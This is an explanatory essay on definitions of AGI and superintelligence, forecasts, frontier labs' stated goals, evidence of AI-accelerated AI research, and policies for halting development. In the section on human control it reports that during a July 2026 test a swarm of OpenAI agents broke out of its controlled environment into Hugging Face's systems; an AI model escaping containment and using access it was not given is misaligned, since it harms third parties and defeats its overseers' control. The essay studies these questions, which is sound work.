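# Building AI that outperforms humans at all tasks: what the frontier labs aim for and whether it should be halted

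## What it means for AI to outperform humans at all tasks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that performs about as well as people across most or all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, say they are working towards such systems. Many researchers, and lately some of the companies' own leaders, want the work to slow down or stop. Anyone who wants to build or ban such a system has to say what would count as one, and people give quite different answers.

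These systems would develop from today's frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that make them are called frontier labs. Most frontier models are large language models, programs with an enormous number of adjustable values that are set through training rather than by programmers. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. Later, the developer has it attempt tasks, such as writing a program that passes a test, and adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Training uses compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres, and adding compute has long been a reliable way to make models more capable. Alignment is the work of making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Training does not guarantee alignment, because the developer rewards behaviour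 that scores well and cannot simply determine the system's aims by inspecting its values.

### Five definitions

OpenAI's Charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use nearly the same wording in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), but limit the definition to "economically relevant" domains. They call this the least controversial definition and concede that the field has not agreed on one.

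In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define several levels of performance instead of a single threshold. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. They define superintelligence as the top level, where a system outperforms everyone.

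In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult. They score it on ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories, and weight each equally. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60%. GPT-5 scored close to zero on storing new memories, which the total alone doesn't show.

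The strictest definition comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Definition | Tasks | Human comparison | Cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, at no stated level | Not mentioned | Not excluded |
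| Bostrom | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans, by a wide margin | Not mentioned | Outside a definition about cognition |
| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Skilled adults, from the median to the very best | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | Not mentioned | No manual skill among the ten |
| AI Impacts | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Included |

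### Four test cases

A system could do every computer-based job better than anyone alive and still be unable to fix a leaking pipe. Morris and colleagues would place it at their highest level. It would also meet Bostrom's definition, and it could get full marks on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues. It would not meet the AI Impacts definition until somebody built a robot that was both better and cheaper than a plumber. OpenAI's Charter gives no clear answer, because it does not specify whether "most" economically valuable work is measured by hours, wages or number of occupations. These differences would matter a great deal in a law, since a ban that used the AI Impacts wording would not cover a system that could already do the computer work of AI research better than anyone.

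A system might also outperform any individual and still lose to a large firm. No single engineer can design an airliner, and a system that outperformed every individual engineer might not be able to either. None of the five definitions explicitly requires a system to outperform organisations. In an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community were themselves superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do badly at things that one brain does easily, such as holding a conversation. The gap between the system and the firm may not last long, though. A lab that has one AI engineer can run thousands of copies of it, and the comparison then depends on whether the copies can divide up the work, catch each other's mistakes and keep a project on course for years.

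A system that matches experts at a hundred times the cost fails the AI Impacts test, but the other four definitions don't consider price. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has proposed the "expenditure horizon", a dollar measure of how cost-effectively AI agents solve problems. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, early results were underwhelming on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, though newer models could change that. Price can also enter a definition indirectly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI that the leading AI company would keep for coding even if it had to fire its human software engineers to do so. A hundredfold price is decisive for an employer but matters much less to a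 government worried about one dangerous use, since a rich state might pay it once, and cheaper computing would let the same system meet a cost requirement with no gain in ability.

In some roles, such as juror or parent, being human is part of the task. A machine might weigh evidence better than twelve citizens and still not be a jury of the defendant's peers. AI Impacts tells its survey respondents to ignore aspects of a task for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, and gives jury service as the example. Without such an exception, no AI could outperform humans at all tasks, but somebody has to decide which roles the exception covers. It probably covers parents. Whether it covers therapists, priests, primary school teachers and elected politicians is open to argument, and the answer may change with what people come to accept.

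### How wording moves the forecasts

Surveys of researchers show how much these choices matter. An early one, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Its median estimate was a 50% chance of such a machine around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts later used the same term for a much more demanding standard.

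AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the 2023 edition, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, and of full automation of labour, the occupations question, by 2116. Both dates were earlier than in the previous edition, which had put full automation at 2164.

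The survey's next edition, published in September 2026, used answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives an even-odds date of 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, a gap of 56 years. The researchers do not know why the gap is so large, but suggest that differences in definition and phrasing explain part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* offers another reason, which is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This fits badly with the survey's instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. It seems likelier that people who picture actual jobs think of obstacles that they do not think of when asked about "every task". A headline could accurately cite either 2042 or 2098 from the same survey.

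Each edition of the survey has forecast an earlier date for AI outperforming humans at every task. The date was 2061 in the 2016 edition, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, and the expected wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. For the latest edition, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Only about 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at frontier labs are probably under-represented, since their employers publish less and less at those venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

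That under-representation may matter, because people inside the labs expect much more from AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. Staff see unreleased models and use AI heavily, but they also chose to work at a company that is betting on rapid progress, so their answers could reflect better information, self-selection or both.

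### The objection that the goal is ill-defined

Some critics think AGI is a bad thing to aim at or argue about. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus. People with incompatible aims use the same word, so they never debate which aims are worth pursuing. The paper also argues that such a loose goal encourages bad science and lets choices about values pass for technical ones. It recommends that researchers name several specific goals instead. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is specialised, so a machine that matched it would not be general either.

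An October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews gives the critics some support. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 52.4% said that reaching it requires a fundamental discovery. The sample is small, but the respondents were given the same definition and could use the same products, so their disagreement is hard to explain by missing data alone.

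The usual reply is that a category can have clear cases even if its boundary is vague. Midnight is clearly night, though nobody can name the minute at which day becomes night. Similarly, a system that did every kind of computer work better than the best specialists, at low cost and in many copies, would be a superintelligence or close to it on most of the definitions above.

So the objection tells against AGI as a research target, and much less against the claim that such systems could exist.

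Vagueness makes rules harder to write. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may surpass human intelligence. But as Business Standard points out, there is no agreed measure of how far a system can exceed human capability before restrictions should apply.

### How near systems were in late 2026

The familiar rankings of AI models compare them with each other and do not show how far any of them is from a skilled person. For example, in November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, listed the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 61.

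METR's time horizon comes closer to comparing AI with humans. It measures task length by how long a skilled person needs, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. But models have become too capable for the test. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks that a model fails to estimate the limits of its ability, and that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks. The tasks are also well-defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of what people do at work. Lifland and colleagues add that nobody knows what time horizon a model would need to qualify as an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

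*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) offers a broader measure of AI performance on ordinary office work. Experienced workers evaluated AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if the trend holds. But they count output of "minimally sufficient quality" as a success, so a system could succeed at every task without outperforming any human.

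Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the history of four capability measures and checked which curve best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

#### Recursive self-improvement

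AI might progress quickly from AGI to superintelligence if AI systems took over AI research. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do it faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) uses the term more strictly to mean that a system designs and develops its successor without human intervention. Much of the disagreement over whether recursive self-improvement has begun comes from switching between these two definitions. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of researchers said that the capability already exists, while 35% put it between three and 25 years away.

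Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic based the percentages on ratings made by its own models. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR spent eleven weeks on it, saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and held about fifteen interviews. It concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the speed-up is probably due to AI (quoted at length in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's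 own index of benchmark scores has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, with wide uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher numbers. In informal polls, users of the best internal model rated themselves around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how a huge gain for individuals can shrink to a modest one for a company. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by

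1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *s* at 12 and *p* at 55%, the overall speed-up is about 2. The 55% is an illustration, not METR's estimate. Even if AI sped up that 55% infinitely, the overall speed-up would be only about 2.2, so further gains depend mostly on whether AI can take over the remaining work.

If AI doubled the speed of research but never raised it further, progress would be steady at twice the previous pace. For progress to become explosive, each gain in capability would have to speed up research further, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and that it was not confident in its current one.

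There are good reasons to treat the headline figure with caution. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveat that the acceleration might be confined to tasks that a computer can grade and not extend to "messy" ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a less established source, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how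 to go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR has quickly raised its assessments of what AI can do. In May 2026, METR (2026) pointed to evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was incapable of research and development in key domains. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also found that newer models appear to speed software developers up, whereas those of early 2025 had slowed them down.

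In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on the prospect of an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that, under some of the paper's tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. According to Zvi, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his baseline for such an explosion to 2027 after METR's report. Zvi takes the danger seriously but thinks that people have revised their expectations too much and should also be ready to reach 2029 with things looking mostly normal.

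Other evidence points to slower progress. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose expert panel finds that adding ever more compute and data is running into constraints on both. The panel adds that the frontier has shifted towards reasoning, so progress is continuing by a different method. Research judgement may be a harder obstacle. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests judgement about which AI safety research is worth doing, and Zvi reports that when a shortcut is removed from it, newer models score worse than older ones, with some of OpenAI's scoring below chance. The models may lack this judgement, or they may disagree with whoever wrote the answers, a kind of dispute that no automatic grader can settle.

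## What the frontier labs say they are trying to build

Most of the leading labs have put their goal in writing, some several times, and the wording has changed as their models improved. OpenAI has the longest record and has made the most changes.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, says the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This wording is more careful than that of The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), which reported that the mission was now to develop AGI. The Charter says OpenAI will try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. OpenAI plans to build as well as advise because it says safety advocacy without leading technology would not be enough to influence what happens. The Charter also makes an unusual promise to stop competing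 with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values and comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI added superintelligence to its public plans in 2023. In a post quoted in Vox's *OpenAI wants to build systems smarter than us*, Altman called the transition to a world with superintelligence perhaps the most important project in human history, and a scary one. Chris Morris (2024) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* that by September 2024 Altman thought superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away (three thousand days is a little over eight years).

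The clearest change of aim came in January 2025, when Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". His reason was that superintelligent tools could speed up scientific discovery far beyond what people can do alone, and so make the world richer. That December, he said in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the company was almost certain to build superintelligence within the next ten years.

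OpenAI also has a nearer target, an automated AI researcher. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and do more advanced AI research by March 2028, as The Information reported. The following June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, listed an automated AI researcher first among the company's three main goals, ahead of a faster-growing economy and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They were less definite about timing, writing that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, returns to the firmer prediction and specifies that the automated researcher would work under human supervision.

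OpenAI's main stated reason for this target is that automated researchers could help to solve alignment, which is itself a hard research problem. But OpenAI adds that it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, and admits that it does not know how to get all the way there safely. OpenAI will find it hard to maintain both positions for long, because recursive self-improvement mainly requires an automated researcher. The two differ in whether people still set the research priorities and decide when to scale up, which OpenAI says they do.

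In the June plan, Altman and Pachocki write that "entirely automating everything" would be unfulfilling and dangerous. But a system that meets the Charter's definition could do most economically valuable work better than people. For people to keep some of that work, someone will have to choose not to use the system for it.

The promise to assist a rival has become less prominent. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) said OpenAI's goal was to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible, but the promise is not among his five principles. He did expect that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The Charter, which contains the promise, was still on the company's website in June 2026.

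### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI, which he considers imprecise and loaded with science-fiction associations. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he used the term "powerful AI" for a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, use a computer as a remote worker would, and carry out tasks that take days or weeks. There would be enough computing power to run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

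Amodei's definition includes copies of the AI, unlike the definitions that compare AI with one person at a time. Its "most relevant fields" is still narrower than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", and Amodei does not say that superintelligence is the goal.

*Machines of Loving Grace* is mainly about what such a system could do for medicine, poverty and democracy. Amodei's companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), uses the same definition and covers the dangers, including AI that acts against its developers' wishes and people using AI to seize power. Together, the essays present Anthropic's purpose as getting humanity through the arrival of powerful AI, which Amodei treats as nearly inevitable. In the second essay, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology untenable, though he thought democracies could proceed a little more carefully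 if they denied advanced chips to authoritarian rivals.

Eight months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and work on preventing the risks needed time to keep up. His reasons for building AI had not changed. He wrote that a company that declines to build it deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. He also gave a more personal reason, that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

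Anthropic also has a justification that most of its rivals do not stress. Amodei thinks the risks depend on who builds AI and how, so a careful developer can make the whole industry safer by setting an example that others copy. On this view, Anthropic would have a reason to exist even if it expected other labs' models to provide all the same benefits as its own. The justification holds only if Anthropic's example influences the industry more than the competition it adds does, which is hard to measure.

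### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 and owned by Google since 2014, used to describe its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Its current mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. That could describe almost any AI company, but its technical papers are more specific. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, plans for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which Morris and colleagues call the "virtuoso" level. Shah and colleagues also see no fundamental obstacle to AI exceeding human level. The company is therefore preparing for systems beyond AGI, but unlike OpenAI, it has not said that it is now aiming for them.

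In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told The Verge that the company needed general intelligence to build the products it wanted. In July 2025 he wrote in a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to bring it to everyone. He expected people to direct it towards their own goals, probably through devices such as smart glasses. He contrasted this with labs that, as he described them, want to automate all valuable work centrally and have everyone live on the proceeds. His main caveat was that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

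In November 2025 Microsoft created a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. He said it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", advanced AI built to work in the service of people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. In his own announcement, Suleyman said he wanted systems that solve particular problems, with medical diagnosis as a leading example, and rejected an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. The timing also has a commercial explanation, since a new contract with OpenAI had freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own the month before.

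### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, less than four months after signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training more powerful models. The company's stated aim is to understand the true nature of the universe, and Musk said it would build AGI to do so. He also argued that this aim would make the AI safer, because an AI curious about everything would find humanity too interesting to destroy. This is a weak safeguard, since an AI that preserved humans out of interest could still confine them, as people do with animals.

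Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. They said the company's only goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that it would sell nothing before then, so that commercial pressure could not rush the work. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever has since become less sure about building in private until the end, and in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he saw more value in introducing the public to powerful AI gradually. He has also joined Anthropic's chief executive and others in supporting a statement, reproduced in Clark's newsletter, which warns that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that society may need the option to buy time.

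### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek has published much less about its purpose than OpenAI or Anthropic. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, he said the company's goal was AGI, which might take two, five or ten years but would happen within a lifetime. He said curiosity was a large part of the motive, and he prioritized research over consumer products.

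Alibaba, the e-commerce company, has been the more explicit of the two. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary goal in AI. That September, at its annual cloud conference, he called AGI only a starting point and presented a three-stage roadmap to superintelligence, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu expects large models to become a new kind of operating system that runs on cloud computing, which Alibaba sells.

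Wu announced the roadmap in a speech in September 2025, and Alibaba had announced the investment of over $53 billion that February. Both came before the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call for prohibition from October. Roussel and colleagues repeat a claim by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, that Wu announced both shortly after the statement. The roadmap is still evidence that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, but Wu could not have been responding to the statement.

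### Three kinds of aim

Some labs want to build AI that surpasses humans at everything, some want AI that surpasses them within stated bounds, and some want to build useful products that happen to require a general system. The table lists each lab under the aim that fits it best.

| Lab | Closest kind | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Everything | Since November 2026 it has wanted limits on how far AI surpasses people |
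| Anthropic | Everything | "Most relevant fields", and a mission about a safe transition |
| Google DeepMind | Everything | AGI is the declared goal, and superintelligence only a prospect |
| Safe Superintelligence | Everything | Good fit |
| DeepSeek | Everything | AGI only, with little on what would follow |
| Alibaba | Everything | The roadmap also promotes its cloud business |
| Microsoft | Within bounds | Good fit, though nobody has said how the bounds would be enforced |
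| Meta | Useful products | Zuckerberg now names superintelligence as the goal |
| xAI | None | The aim is knowledge, with AGI as the means |

Meta's goal of "personal superintelligence" is hard to classify because "personal" describes who directs the system and doesn't limit what it can do. A billion personal superintelligences would raise most of the same questions about control as one central system.

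The sorting reflects differences between the companies more than differences between their models. All nine train general-purpose models by broadly similar methods, and more compute helps both a lab that wants a better assistant and one that wants to surpass humanity. A law against *aiming* at superintelligence would therefore be easy to evade, since a company could continue the same training run after changing its mission statement.

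### From AGI to superintelligence to human control

OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Microsoft all shifted to talking about superintelligence in 2025. One likely reason is that AGI had begun to look close and a little disappointing. TIME reported that in December 2024 Altman guessed AGI would come sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", with a long continuation from there to superintelligence. A company near its original goal also needs a further one to keep raising money on the same scale.

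Talk of human control predates the statements of 2026. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "human control" among its principles, and the blogger Manton Reece (2025) quoted OpenAI's language about human supervision in March 2025. At that stage control was a standard for designing ever more capable systems, and during 2026 it also became a reason to limit how capable they get.

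During a test in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of its controlled environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that Altman described the episode as the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy.

In September, Pachocki recalled in *An Alien Mind* (2026) the night in 2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. In a later passage, he calls for extreme caution and says that OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling if necessary (quoted in *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, on OpenAI's forum). He also wanted governments and companies to cooperate so that humans "remain in control of the future" (quoted in Outlook Business), a phrase OpenAI later used as a title.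 Altman agreed with Amodei's call to slow down but stressed that pacing does not mean stopping (*'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, The Free Press Journal). By early November, Altman said that the need for human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress" (*Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, The Tribune).

Both companies also published longer statements in November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence outstrips people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company would permanently forgo superintelligence if getting it required giving up human control over the future, and it thinks every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. In *We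 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed principles for legislation to slow it. He believes AI can be built safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

These commitments have different triggers. OpenAI's depends on whether people would keep control, while Anthropic's depends on what Anthropic believes about safety. Anthropic has bet its existence on safe AI, so its commitment would take effect only if it decided that it had been wrong. Amodei's promise is at least consistent with his claim that a worldwide stop is infeasible, since Anthropic could still stop on its own.

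In his commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026) dismissed OpenAI's post as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since Altman says that the limits can rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, and OpenAI insists in the post on building smarter AI. But a movable limit can still constrain a developer who has to produce real evidence before moving it.

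### Whether the labs mean what they say

For years many people did not take OpenAI's mission seriously. In a 2019 conversation that Vox later quoted, a journalist told Greg Brockman that most of the company's critics considered AGI a fairy tale. Brockman replied that some people did not even believe that OpenAI believed in it.

Some critics see talk of superintelligence, including the warnings about it, as mostly advertising. They argue that a company that says its product might escape human control is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Critics also accuse the labs of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit themselves. Large labs can afford audits and licences that might ruin a start-up or a developer that gives its models away. In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, of attempting this,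 and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the same of Anthropic two years later. LeCun had his own interest in the matter, since he worked for Meta, which was releasing its models openly. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype and capture.

The term AGI has financial significance. *The OpenAI Mission*, by Brockman and Sutskever, explained the AGI mission on the day in 2019 that OpenAI announced a new legal structure, created largely to raise capital. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a different definition of AGI: AI that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. At that point Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology, so both companies had a financial interest in when the term was applied. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* describes the arrangement as it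 stood in early 2025.

Altman sometimes tries to lower expectations. Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that, two weeks after announcing the turn to superintelligence, he told excited followers to calm down about rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because lowering expectations before a product launch is also good marketing.

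Spending is better evidence of what the labs are trying to build. Altman concedes that buying huge amounts of compute while revenue is relatively small looks weird. Meta paid about $14 billion in 2025 for just under half of Scale AI, a data company, and hired Scale's chief executive to run a new superintelligence lab. But a company that only expected to sell a lot of office software might also buy chips and hire expensive people.

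Research targets are harder to dismiss as marketing, because an automated AI researcher is first of all a tool for the lab itself. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, or more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The research organisation as a whole was running 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. These are OpenAI's own figures, and customer prices overstate what the computing costs it. Still, few companies would reorganise their research around a goal they had adopted only for marketing. The marketing explanation fits Safe Superintelligence even less well, since it has raised billions of dollars with no product to advertise.

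None of this refutes the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer rules that hurt its competitors. One can judge such a proposal by asking who it would burden. Some of the labs' offers mainly burden the labs themselves. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access before any law required it, and OpenAI has decided to publish a commercially sensitive measure of its models' progress. A proposal to require a licence of every developer, however small, would deserve more suspicion.

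The evidence that the labs intend to build these systems is therefore fairly strong, but it doesn't show that they would keep their promises to stop. A lab shows that it means to build every time it buys chips, whereas a promise to stop is tested only when its condition is met and stopping is expensive. Altman has said that he would tell investors to their faces that he was acting against their financial interest for the good of humanity. OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost". A lab can limit the loss from a restriction by shifting computing to other models. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the training workloads it analysed, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop.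 OpenAI has shown that it will accept a temporary delay to one model, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence.

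## What halting can mean: prohibitions, pauses, slower pacing and capability limits

"Halting" can refer to at least four policies. A prohibition is a legal ban on developing superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. A pause stops specified work for a set time or until a condition holds. Pacing slows capability gains so that safety work can keep up. A capability limit caps how capable a system may be, and the cap rises only when developers show that their safeguards are good enough.

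### Five questions

These labels don't tell a lab what it would have to do. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice, so its opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want. Five questions make the proposals easier to compare:

- What activity stops?
- Who has to stop?
- What triggers the stop?
- What ends it?
- Who checks?

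It matters which activity is halted, because a lab trains a model, uses it internally (including for research on the next one) and sells access to it. As Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using today's models exactly as before, though many people who hear "slow down AI" picture ChatGPT being shut down. A company can also keep building but hold finished models back from the public for longer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, since capabilities would grow just as fast inside the lab.

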